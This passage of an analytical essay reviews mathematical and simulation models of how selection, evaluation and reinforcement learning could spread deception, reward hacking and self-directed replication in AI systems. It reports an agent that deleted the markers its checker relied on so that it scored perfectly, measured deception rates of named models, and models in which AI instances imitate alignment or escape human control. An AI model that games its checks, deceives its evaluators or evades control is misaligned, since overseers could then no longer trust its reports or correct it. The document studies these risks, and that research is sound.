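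The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a design with a probability of one in a trillion is present as a tiny share and can grow. A loop that produces a few hundred agents will probably never try that design, and $f^*$ is then an unrealistic prediction of where the loop will end.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees much less. A new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber everything older, including all the locked copies. If most of those offspring have zero fitness, and the same thing happens again in the next generation, such programs can keep making up almost a fraction $1-\eta$ of the population. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values, but it is not known whether it can also keep returning to low ones.

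The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a practical mechanism similar to locking, because every working agent stays in it unchanged and keeps some chance of becoming a parent. Zhang and colleagues report that their best agent descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. When they ran the system without an archive, it always modified its latest working version. One poor modification then made later improvements harder, and the system ended with a lower score.

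### From fitness to usefulness

Locking preserves whatever earns resources, so its value to people depends on how fitness relates to usefulness. Harris treats a program's usefulness as random, with a distribution that depends on its fitness, and assumes that a population's usefulness is the sum of its programs' contributions. Let $u(f)$ be the mean usefulness of programs with fitness $f$. If $u$ is bounded and continuous, then under $\eta$-locking with bounded fitness the population's expected usefulness converges to $u(f^*)$. This is because almost all programs end up with fitness near $f^*$, and their mean usefulness is near $u(f^*)$ since $u$ is continuous. The few others have little effect because $u$ is bounded.

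The limit $u(f^*)$ may be low. Suppose $u(f) = f(2-f)$, so that usefulness rises until fitness reaches 1 and then declines. A population that converges to a fitness of 2 ends with an expected usefulness of zero, even though its earlier programs were useful.

If losses are unbounded, expected usefulness may not converge to $u(f^*)$. Harris's example is $u(f) = \log f$, for which any positive share of programs with zero fitness makes expected usefulness minus infinity. In a less extreme case, the share of harmful programs could halve each generation while the damage per program triples. Expected damage would then grow by half each generation, even as the misaligned share goes to zero. A shrinking share is therefore reassuring only if the harm one misaligned program can do is limited.

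### When deception adds to fitness

People who judge an AI system may reward it for seeming useful when it is not. Harris models this by describing each program with two traits, its capability $c$ and its strategy for deceiving evaluators $d$, and by adding their contributions to fitness:

$$f_{(c,d)} = f_C(c) + f_D(d).$$

Offspring inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. The best capability and the best deception can therefore be reached together, which makes the highest reachable fitness $f^* = f_C^* + f_D^*$, the sum of the highest reachable contributions from each trait. Under $\eta$-locking with bounded fitness, average total fitness converges to $f^*$. Neither trait's average contribution can exceed its own maximum, so both must converge to their maxima.

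Suppose, for example, that capability adds 1 to a basic program's fitness and 2 to a capable program's, and that deception adds 0.2. The four kinds of program then have these fitnesses.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Capable | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Suppose locked copies of all four kinds already exist, with the basic, honest kind making up 97% of the population and the other three kinds 1% each. Each kind then multiplies by its fitness every generation.

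| Generation | Capable | Deceptive | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 46% | 30% | 1.52 |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 2.11 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 87% | 2.17 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 2.20 |

Capability spreads first because it contributes more to fitness. Deception spreads along with it, and once nearly all programs are capable, deception accounts for almost all of the remaining rise in fitness. Developers who looked only at average fitness would see steady improvement throughout. In the two-type model's terms, capable deceivers have a relative pass rate of 1.1 compared with capable honest programs.

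That advantage shrinks as capability grows. If capability contributed 100 and deception still added 0.2, deceptive programs would gain only 0.2% per generation, and their ratio to honest ones would take nearly 350 generations to double. The change would hardly be noticeable in a loop that runs for 80 rounds. The size of the reward for deception determines whether the population reaches the long-run state described by the theorem within any relevant time.

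Auditing can reverse the result. If evaluators catch deception and withdraw resources for it, $f_D$ is negative for every deceptive strategy they catch. If they catch every deceptive strategy the programs can reach, honesty has the highest $f_D$, and the same theorem predicts that honest programs take over. But because the theorem concerns the best reachable strategy, an audit that catches nearly every kind of deception still fails if the programs can reach one kind that evaluators reward.

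### Inherited traits and interacting lineages

Independent inheritance is a strong assumption, and existing models show links between capability and deception. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a check that covered only part of the work. In the second version of the coding tasks, DeepSeek V4-Flash deceived in 44% of cases and the stronger V4-Pro in 22%. Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern, with 28% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% for Claude Opus 5. However, in tasks that required the models to report what their tools had done, Haiku 4.5 deceived in 67% of cases and Opus 5 in 36%.

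Capability thus seems to have no consistent effect on deception. However, the closely related Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 have deception rates within about five percentage points of each other in all three kinds of task, with and without inducements. This similarity would fit a tendency to deceive that passes from one model to the next, but shared training data and methods could also explain it. None of these models designed another, so the comparison cannot directly test how self-designed successors would inherit capability and a tendency to deceive.

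Harris's result does not require the two traits to be fully independent. The convergence theorem holds for any pattern of inheritance, so the result only requires that programs close to the best in both traits can be reached. A correlation between the traits affects how long the process takes, but the outcome changes only if some combinations are impossible. If no capable program in the example could be deceptive, the highest fitness would be 2.0, and capable honest programs would take over. If basic programs had a deceptive strategy worth 1.5 that capable ones could not use, basic deceptive programs would reach a fitness of 2.5 and take over, and the loop would lose both capability and honesty.

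The model also assumes that lineages do not interact. Each program's fitness is fixed regardless of which other programs are running, and programs cannot communicate, form coalitions or merge their code. Merging would probably make it easier for a program to become both highly capable and good at deception, because it could take each trait from a different lineage. Other interactions could hold deception back. For example, deceptive and honest programs might coexist if evaluators write new tests for tricks that become common.

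Interaction matters most when people lose control of reproduction. The abstract of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the abstract, even very simple systems reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios. Harris's model is a breeder scenario, since people allocate all the resources, but deception still spreads. Controlling reproduction therefore does not prevent deception if the breeders choose programs based on impressions that the programs can influence.

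### Designs that respond to the scorer

Programs in Harris's model cannot change how they design successors in response to the state of the population, but real coding agents do respond to their scores. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent analyses the logs of its own evaluation and then proposes the next feature to build. The tree can represent this as long as the scorer stays the same, because the probabilities $Q_{mn}$ can already reflect what a parent learns from its logs. This feedback makes parents more likely to produce designs that the scorer rewards, including those that exploit its flaws, so the population may approach $f^*$ much sooner.

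The fixed tree is inadequate when the scorer or the population changes during the loop. A program might then design one kind of successor for a lenient evaluator and another for a strict one. Fitness would also have to vary over time, and there might be no single $f^*$ for the population to converge to.

### Replacing human judgement with automated criteria

Harris tentatively suggests that developers could reduce selection for deceiving people by allocating resources through purely automated criteria, such as performance on benchmarks. If human impressions don't affect fitness, a program gains no advantage by misleading people. He adds that such a loop could still select for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

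In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the language model inside the agents sometimes pretended to use a tool by writing an invented command and its result as ordinary text. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations, automatically scoring agents on how well they avoided this behaviour. The agent's program inserted special markers into the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted this as fake tool use.

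One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool results from its output. Another reached the full 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that inserted the markers the checker relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker no longer found any invented results. An honest agent could at best have tied with it. The experimenters had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

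That score involved no human judgement, so the experiment supports Harris's warning about reward hacking. The agent raised its score by destroying evidence of a fault, which also suggests that hacking a test can be close to deceiving a person. Xu and colleagues found less deception in coding tasks, which come with automated tests, than in the other tasks. Under inducement, the nine models deceived in an average of 37% of coding tasks, 51% of tool-reporting tasks and 87% of multi-step tasks. The coding figure is still high, and it includes attempts to exploit the tests. These rates describe finished models, so they do not show what repeated selection by automated tests would produce.

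Automated tests can accept programs that a person would reject. Developers still choose the tests, inspect the winning agents and repair the scorer when they notice a hack, as they could once they saw that the markers were gone. Programs whose hacks go unnoticed continue to receive resources, so even a fully automated score can favour programs that mislead the people who maintain it.

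## Simulated populations whose beliefs pass the test but do harm

Harris's theorem about deception describes the long-run behaviour of an infinitely divisible population. In April 2026, Jonathan Elsworth Eicher published simulations of small populations over a limited number of generations, in which the test could also change. In Eicher's earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, a population has 300 models, each model holds 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, and a run lasts 100 generations. Some of these settings may have changed before the April paper.

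A belief here is any piece of information in a model that influences its behaviour. Each belief $b$ has a signal $a(b)$, which is how good it makes the model look on an alignment test, and a true value $v(b)$, which is how much good or harm it does. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative, even if nothing in the model intends to deceive anyone. If we count every belief with negative value as misaligned, the deceptive beliefs are the misaligned ones that make the model look good on the test.

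### The fitness rule

Each test question $q$ activates some of a model's beliefs, each with a strength $A(b,q)$. The model's score on the question is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by strength. Its fitness is the average score over the $n$ questions that activate at least one of its beliefs:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_q \frac{\sum_b A(b,q)\,a(b)}{\sum_b A(b,q)}.$$

Suppose a question activates two beliefs equally. One has a signal of 0.9 and a value of −1, and the other has a signal of 0.3 and a value of 0.5. The model scores 0.6 on this question, although the average value of the two beliefs is −0.25.

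Models then reproduce with probabilities given by the softmax function, which turns scores into shares:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. At $\beta = 1$, a model that scores 0.1 more than another has 11% more offspring on average. At $\beta = 15$, it has about 4.5 times as many.

### How many beliefs are deceptive at the start

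In the simplest simulations, signals and values follow a bivariate normal distribution. Both have mean zero and standard deviation one, and their correlation $\rho$ measures how well the test reflects true value. We can generate such a pair from two independent standard normal numbers, $v$ and $z$, by setting

$$a = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z.$$

If we plot $v$ and $z$ as coordinates, the points are equally dense in every direction from the origin. The condition $v < 0$ selects half of the plane, and so does $a > 0$. The two halves overlap in a wedge whose angle $\theta$ satisfies $\cos\theta = \rho$. The deceptive share is the wedge's fraction of the full circle:

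$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi} = \frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the angle is 60 degrees, so one belief in six (16.7%) is deceptive. At $\rho = 0.8$ the share is still 10.2%, or about five beliefs per model. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) calls the formula behind these shares Sheppard's formula, after an 1899 paper. But Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces an equivalent formula to Stieltjes in 1889.

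Half of all beliefs have negative value at the start, whatever $\rho$ is. If a positive signal counts as a pass, then at $\rho = 0.5$ the test passes a third of the harmful beliefs and two thirds of the beneficial ones. That gives a relative pass rate $w$ of 1/2 and a Youden's index $J$ of 1/3. In the two-type model, a scorer with these pass rates would soon remove most misaligned versions. Eicher's test cannot, because selection copies whole models, each with a mixture of beneficial and harmful beliefs.

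### Selection without mutation

Eicher built the simulations up in five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 varies $\rho$ or $\beta$ alone, and level 1 varies them together. At both levels, children are exact copies of their parents, and each question activates a random tenth of the beliefs. The earlier write-up lists 50 runs for most settings and 25 where two parameters vary at once.

The final deceptive share fell from 0.347 at $\rho = 0$ to zero at $\rho = 1$, where signal and value are identical. But the models' test scores hardly depended on $\rho$, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told whether the test was useless or perfect.

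At $\rho = 0$ the deceptive share rose by almost ten percentage points from its starting value of 25%. It rose because more of the surviving harmful beliefs have positive signals, which makes them deceptive by definition. The harmful share itself should stay at about 50%, because signals are unrelated to value at $\rho = 0$.

A rough calculation gives an increase of about the right size. The average signal of a model's 50 random beliefs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14, and the best of 300 models typically has an average of about 0.4. In a model like that, around 66% of beliefs have positive signals, and half of those are harmful, so the deceptive share is about 33%.

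$\beta$ had little effect on where a run ended for the same reason. Exact copying creates no new combinations of beliefs, so selection can only choose among the 300 starting models. Strong selection settles on a winner almost at once, while weak selection takes longer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls this selection-induced concentration and distinguishes it from adaptation, in which the system itself keeps changing in response to the scorer.

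The outcome also depends on chance. Even at $\rho = 0.8$, the population ends up with whichever deceptive beliefs the winning model happened to hold, so repeated runs with the same settings give different results.

### Three clusters of beliefs

Level 2 replaces the single distribution with three clusters. In the earlier write-up, the standard deviation within each cluster is 0.5 for values and 0.3 for signals, and values and signals are uncorrelated. We can use these settings to calculate how many beliefs in each cluster meet the definition of deceptive.

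| Cluster | Mean value | Mean signal | Beliefs that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 | 91% |

Nearly a third of the neutral cluster is deceptive, because its values are spread around a mean close to zero. The initial share of deceptive beliefs therefore includes part of the neutral cluster as well as the deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster's proportion was 10%, the final deceptive share was 0.318. *Evolution of Alignment and Values* describes a final share above the starting proportion as "a troubling result", but this comparison does not show that selection tripled the amount of deception.

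If the other two clusters divide the remaining 90% equally, the deceptive share starts at 27%. If they keep their listed proportions of 30% each and the program rescales all three clusters to add up to 100%, the share starts at 30%. The increase is therefore between two and five percentage points, not 22.

Selection may not explain all of that increase. Once one model's descendants have taken over, each run's result is the deceptive share among only 50 beliefs, so the average of 50 runs has a standard error of about one percentage point. Chance could plausibly explain an increase of two points, but not five. The listed settings include no run with $\beta = 0$, which would have shown what happens without selection. But Eicher found that $\beta$ had little effect on the deceptive share in this setting, which suggests that selection contributed little.

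There is also no reason to expect a large effect. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, so selection for high scores favours both over the neutral cluster. If selection replaced every neutral belief, the deceptive share would fall to between 23% and 29%, because benign beliefs would take most of their places.

### Mutation raises scores but not true value

At level 3, children inherit their parents' beliefs, but each belief has a small chance of being swapped for another (1% in the earlier write-up). New beliefs therefore keep entering the population, as in mutation–selection balance. Selection can then produce combinations of beliefs that no starting model had, and $\beta$ begins to matter. At $\beta = 15$, the average final score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without.

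Eicher also tried a more structured test, which gave beliefs and questions random positions in a 16-dimensional space. Each question more strongly activated the beliefs that lay in a similar direction. This made little difference alone, with a score of 0.712, but combined with mutation it raised the score to 0.992. Varying the number of questions had a very weak effect.

The scores improved, but true value did not. With mutation, true value ended at −0.058 for $\beta = 1$ and −0.083 for $\beta = 15$. Eicher concludes that even small random changes between generations let evolution support deceptive beliefs.

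The sign of these results depends on the starting mixture, though. The write-up's settings for level 3 are 30% benign, 30% neutral and 40% deceptive beliefs, so the average value is −0.04 before any selection. Removing the neutral beliefs would lower it to −0.10, and both results lie between these figures. If the proportions of benign and deceptive beliefs were reversed, the average would start at +0.10 and selection for signals would leave it there. The simulation therefore shows that selection can raise scores a great deal without improving value, but not that selection generally makes value negative.

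Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, studied how stronger selection affects improvement when scores contain random noise. In their model, each individual inherits a quality, with small mutations, and its score is that quality plus a random error drawn afresh for each individual. Only the highest-scoring individuals reproduce. Letting fewer reproduce speeds up improvement until a critical point. Beyond that point it slows improvement, because those that reproduce are increasingly the ones with lucky scores.

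Luck of this kind is not inherited, so it makes selection less effective but does not accumulate over generations. In Eicher's model, by contrast, the error is a permanent property of each belief. A harmful belief with a high signal therefore has the same advantage in every generation, and descendants inherit that advantage along with the belief.

### Changing the tests and improving the evaluator

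Level 4 compares six alternatives with a baseline that has fixed tests and no mutation. Eicher ran each scenario 53 times. Wider test coverage had no significant effect on the score. Correlated questions raised it by 0.137, probably because they kept activating the same few beliefs. This makes scores vary more between models, which strengthens selection. Mutation alone raised the score by 0.150.

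In two other scenarios, the test responds to the population. In one, the evaluator looks for common deceptive beliefs and periodically adds questions that target them. In the other, the evaluator gradually gets better at recognising value, so the correlation between signal and value increases. A final scenario combines both with mutation. The table shows the changes from the baseline.

| Scenario | Test score | True value |
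|---|---|---|
| Changing the tests | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Improving the evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

Changing only the tests lowered true value. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts. A simpler explanation follows from the fitness rule. A new question can activate a deceptive belief more often, but the belief's signal is still positive because the evaluator misjudges the answers, so the question rewards the models that hold it.

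*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) reached a related conclusion about benchmarks that grow by adding the cases a current model gets wrong. Suppose developers can train a model to an error rate of $\epsilon$ on whatever data they have. If the initial data are representative, three rounds of adding failures, followed by a majority vote of the three models, reduce the error to the order of $\epsilon^2$. Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce it further, because later models may get cases wrong that earlier ones got right. If some labels are wrong, the benchmark increasingly concentrates on the mislabelled cases, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

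Improving the evaluator lowered the deceptive share by 0.044, but it also lowered scores. Eicher describes this loss as economically destructive because developers depend on high scores. Some of the loss is a correction: models with deceptive beliefs score lower once the evaluator stops giving those beliefs high signals, though the models themselves are no worse. True value rose slightly. However, a developer with a stricter evaluator would look worse than a competitor who kept the old one.

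The combined scenario cut the deceptive share by 0.087 with no significant loss of score. About 42% of beliefs are deceptive at the start in the write-up's settings for this level, so a reduction of this size would still leave most of the deceptive beliefs in place.

Eicher attributes the result to synergy between the three changes. The figures for true value suggest some interaction, because the separate effects of changing the tests and improving the evaluator add up to −0.012, far below the combined +0.122. Mutation could account for the difference by introducing new beliefs for the better evaluator to choose from. But Eicher did not test the changes in pairs. Mutation and a better evaluator might have produced the whole improvement without changing the tests, or even a larger one, given what changing the tests did alone.

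In the settings of *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, the combined scenario also had wider test coverage than the others, updated the tests every 12 generations instead of 15 and the evaluator every 18 instead of 20, and aimed for a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Any of these differences might have contributed.

### Beliefs that never change or interact

All these simulations treat beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, but real models do not seem to work this way. *Evolution of Alignment and Values* cites the finding that light training on malicious code can make a language model misaligned in unrelated areas. If one harmful belief can alter many others, a single swap could do far more damage than in the simulations. It might also be easier to detect, because the effects would appear in more places.

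A belief's true value is also fixed from the start, and mutation only draws on the existing pool of beliefs, so no model can invent a better way to deceive or behave well only when it recognises a test. This limitation matters most in the combined scenario, where the evaluator improves but the pool does not change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that updating an evaluator alongside a model is insufficient if the two settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking. Eicher proposes a version in which models actively seek beliefs with high signals and low true value, which would begin to test whether the improvement survives such a response.

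## Whether human rewards can keep alignment from being selected away

In Eicher's simulations, a beneficial belief does not put a model at a disadvantage. In practice, an AI system that spends resources on helping people may have fewer left for making copies of itself. Selection would then work against alignment unless something made up for the loss. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when help from people can make up for it. They extend a model that Brennan and Lo (2012) used in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* to explain why people often make seemingly random and suboptimal decisions.

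### Payoffs in normal generations and after a shock

In this model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. Each cycle of training and deployment is one generation, in which an instance acts in either an aligned or a self-directed way. An aligned instance uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into replication and has $m$ offspring in a normal generation.

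Each generation has probability $q$ of a shock that hits all instances at once, such as a failure of shared model weights or of the power supply. After a shock, each instance leaves only $h_A$ offspring on its own, plus $h_H$ more if people restore it. In generations without a shock, people can reward an instance with resources worth $mB$ extra offspring. They help an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they target aligned instances. The table gives the average number of offspring.

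| | Shock | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $s h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 - c + sB)$ |
| Self-directed | $(1-s)h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 + (1-s)B)$ |

The targeting coefficient is the difference between the two probabilities of getting help:

$$r = s - (1-s) = 2s - 1.$$

If we treat help as a pass from a scorer, $s$ is the true positive rate and $1-s$ is the false positive rate, so $r$ is Youden's index. After a shock, an aligned instance has $r h_H$ more offspring than a self-directed one. In a normal generation it has $m(rB - c)$ more, or fewer if $rB < c$.

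At $s = 1/2$, both kinds of instance receive the same help, but the aligned kind is at a disadvantage because of its alignment, so selection removes alignment. This holds even if aligned work makes people richer and better able to support AI, because every lineage shares that benefit, including those that contributed nothing.

### Why expected log growth decides what survives

Let $\alpha = 1-p$ be the aligned share of a lineage's behaviour. In each generation, the lineage grows by the average of the two rows of the table, weighted by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. As in Harris's model, the geometric mean of these growth factors, or equivalently their average logarithm, determines long-run growth. A fraction $q$ of generations bring shocks, so average log growth per generation approaches

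$$G(\alpha) = q\log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + \alpha r h_H\big] + (1-q)\log\big[m\big(1+(1-s)B-\alpha(c-rB)\big)\big].$$

The lineage with the highest $G$ eventually outnumbers any other by any given factor, even if another has more offspring on average. Suppose shocks come in 5% of generations, alignment reduces offspring by 10%, $m = 2$ and $h_H = 1$. Suppose also that people restore only aligned instances and give no rewards, and that instances cannot restore themselves. A self-directed instance then has 1.9 offspring on average and an aligned one 1.76. But a wholly self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock, which comes after 20 generations on average. A half-aligned lineage grows fastest in the long run, by about 78% per generation, compared with 75% for a fully aligned one.

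Alignment therefore works as insurance, but only if shocks hit the whole lineage together. If they hit each instance independently, a large lineage would grow at the average rate, and with these numbers the self-directed lineage would outgrow the aligned one.

### How accurate the help has to be

When $rB \ge c$, an aligned instance has at least as many offspring as a self-directed one in normal generations and more after a shock. Selection then favours full alignment, however rare shocks are. With a cost of 0.05 and a reward of 0.10, this requires $r \ge 0.5$, which means an accuracy of $s \ge 0.75$. At that threshold, both kinds have $1.025m$ offspring in a normal generation. If the reward is smaller than the cost, rewards alone cannot offset the cost at any accuracy.

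For $s$ above one half and $rB < c$, alignment costs offspring in normal generations and saves them after shocks. Setting the derivative of $G$ to zero gives the best balance:

$$\alpha^* = q\,\frac{1+(1-s)B}{c-rB} - (1-q)\,\frac{1-s+h_A/h_H}{r}.$$

A negative result means no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second term subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get anyway, either because people help them by mistake or because they can restore themselves.

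Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations and instances cannot restore themselves. With the same cost of 0.05 and reward of 0.10, selection favours no alignment below an accuracy of about 65.5% and full alignment above about 69%. Selection can therefore favour full alignment even when rewards alone don't cover its cost, because restoration makes up the difference. The range between these thresholds is narrow, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% would raise the favoured misaligned share from zero to one.

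The next table starts from a case without rewards and changes one thing at a time.

| Setting | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|
| Shocks 2%, cost 5%, accuracy 90%, no rewards, no self-restoration | 28% |
| Shocks in 4% of generations | 68% |
| Cost of 10% | 8% |
| Reward of 2% | 47% |
| Reward of 5% | 100% |
| Accuracy of 80% | 7% |
| Self-restoration a fifth as large as human restoration | 3% |

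These figures assume that instances of a lineage choose independently, so some act in an aligned way and others do not. But copies of one model may well act alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all instances take the same action in each generation, mixing the two behaviours no longer spreads the risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. The 28% in the first row then falls to zero, and accuracy has to reach about 92.5% before selection favours full alignment.

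### The analogy with kin selection

The condition $rB \ge c$ resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a costly trait spreads when $rb > c$. Here $b$ is the benefit to others, $c$ is the cost to the organism that has the trait, and $r$ is the relatedness between that organism and those it benefits. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, model a population of altruistic and selfish organisms that interact in pairs. In their model, relatedness is the probability that an altruist has an altruistic partner minus the probability that a selfish organism has one. Lo and Zhao's $r$ is a difference of the same form, with human help in place of an altruistic partner.

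Human rewards work differently from kin selection, though, because an aligned AI instance collects the reward itself. In kin selection, an altruist loses offspring and its relatives gain them. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) classes benefits that return to the actor through reciprocity or reward as direct, and these don't require relatedness.

Birch also points out that relatedness can come from sources other than family ties, such as a recognisable marker that altruists share, and that its source can affect whether a trait remains stable. The source matters for AI because, while siblings share genes whatever they do, an AI might acquire the signs of alignment that people look for without behaving in an aligned way.

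### Whether favoured alignment lasts

Selection can undermine the conditions that made alignment advantageous. When people offer restoration but no rewards, alignment disappears once $h_A/h_H$, a lineage's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it, reaches $q/((1-q)c)$. This happens even if people target their help perfectly. If shocks occur in 2% of generations ($q = 0.02$) and the cost $c$ is 10%, alignment disappears when a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

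A lineage might acquire the ability to restore itself by putting resources into it. Each unit of resources used for alignment yields $r h_H/c$ extra offspring after a shock. If a unit used for self-restoration yields more, selection switches abruptly from favouring alignment to favouring self-restoration.

Growth of the AI population can have the same effect without any investment. If people can restore only a fixed total, each instance gets less as the number of instances rises. Lo and Zhao prove that if a self-directed population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently. Rewards large enough to offset the disadvantage of alignment would still favour it, but people would have to provide them to an ever larger population.

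People may also stop targeting their help, since checking how an AI behaves takes effort and others share the benefits of alignment. In the model, some people target their help and others help indiscriminately, and children inherit their parents' type. If both types benefit equally, the people who target die out. If those who target keep part of the benefit, targeting can spread, but only once enough people already do it. This part of the model leaves out institutions that could pay for checking collectively, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that actual human responses may depend on such institutions.

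Alignment that people maintain by controlling which AIs replicate erodes after they give up that control if nothing then rewards it. If alignment reduces replication by 5% per AI generation and people help aligned and self-directed lineages equally, a fully aligned lineage shrinks by about 92% relative to a self-directed one over 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation.

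With targeted restoration, the decline is slower and so harder to notice. In three simulated settings, the average aligned share was still at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, although it was heading for 48%, 38% and 20%. Half of the runs took more than 600 AI generations to come close to the final level in the fastest setting, and more than 2,200 in the slowest. Systems that design their own successors might approach these levels sooner. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, such systems adapt to a new environment over 20 times as fast as selection alone.

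Even if an aligned share lasts, it may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms human population growth and aligned AI helps it, and they calculate the aligned share that people need to survive as AI becomes abundant. Without rewards or self-restoration, selection favoured a large enough share in only 2.4% of 400,000 random parameter combinations. A reward of 0.20 raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend on illustrative parameter ranges and are not probabilities of survival. In particular, Lo and Zhao have no data to estimate how often the required kind of shock occurs.

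### Learned rules of conduct

An AI can also learn alignment from rewards, and later training can undo it. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for all instances. Only instances that took that action are copied.

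If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a lineage that sends a share $f$ of its instances to the task has a growth rate of

$$0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f)$$

plus a constant. This is highest at $f = 0.8$. An instance in that lineage earns a reward only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always does the task, but a lineage that always does the task dies out the first time conduct pays. Selection therefore favours breaking the rule exactly as often as people reward doing so, and never if they never reward it. In a test environment that scores only task completion, it favours breaking the rule every time.

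To see how long learned conduct lasts, Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that counts past rewards. Suppose the agent starts out indifferent, and people then reward conduct in all $n_H$ of its encounters with some situation. If it next meets the same situation $n$ times in a test environment that rewards only the task, its probability of breaking the rule becomes

$$\frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

After 100 encounters with people, it takes another 100 in the test environment before the agent breaks the rule half the time. But an evaluator who checks one instance at each encounter will more likely than not see a first violation within 12 encounters. After 1,000 encounters with people, it takes 1,000 in the test environment to reach half, but a first violation is likely within 37. Longer training delays the first violation only in proportion to the square root of its length. An agent that forgets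 is far less stable. If each new encounter moves its behaviour 10% of the way towards whatever earned the reward, it will break the rule at least half the time after at most seven encounters, however long it was trained before.

Brennan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small neural networks trained to predict which action the environment would reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 encounters with the task-only environment in each situation. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it over 97% of the time after three or four encounters. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it.

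Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition, which later training cannot undo even if the rule is wrong. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average.

### When AI learns to imitate alignment

Lo and Zhao do not let targeting accuracy fall as AI gets better at looking aligned. We can relax this assumption by letting the probability of being rewarded vary separately for aligned and self-directed instances. Rewards then cover the cost of alignment when $JB \ge c$, where $B$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $J$, Youden's index, is the first probability minus the second. With a reward of 0.10 and a cost of 0.05, the condition holds easily if people reward 90% of aligned instances and 10% of self-directed ones. If self-directed instances learn to obtain the reward 40% of the time, the condition only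 just holds, and above 40% it fails.

The paper considers imitation in a separate model, in which people penalise instances that they judge to be self-directed. An instance can comply, remain openly self-directed and risk the penalty, imitate alignment, or escape human control and replicate. If compliance reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, imitation by 15% and escape by 20%, and people misjudge 10% of the instances that do not imitate or escape, compliance is favoured only when the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. A weaker penalty favours open self-direction, while a stronger one favours imitation because people sometimes penalise compliant instances by mistake but never penalise successful imitators.

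If imitation is less burdensome than compliance, no penalty can make compliance win. Lo and Zhao assume that imitators can pass these checks but that people can detect them through the observations that later guide their help. Without that assumption, imitators would receive the same rewards and restoration as aligned instances. Deception would then increase fitness, as it does in Harris's model, and the less burdensome behaviour would win, however generous people were.

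## Reinforcement learning with a checker that makes mistakes

Selection in Lo and Zhao's model acts on whole AI instances, whereas reinforcement learning changes how likely a single language model is to give each answer. In January 2026, Rad and colleagues published a mathematical model of training with a faulty checker, in which the misaligned share $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer to a given question.

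### One update with GRPO

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

1. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight.
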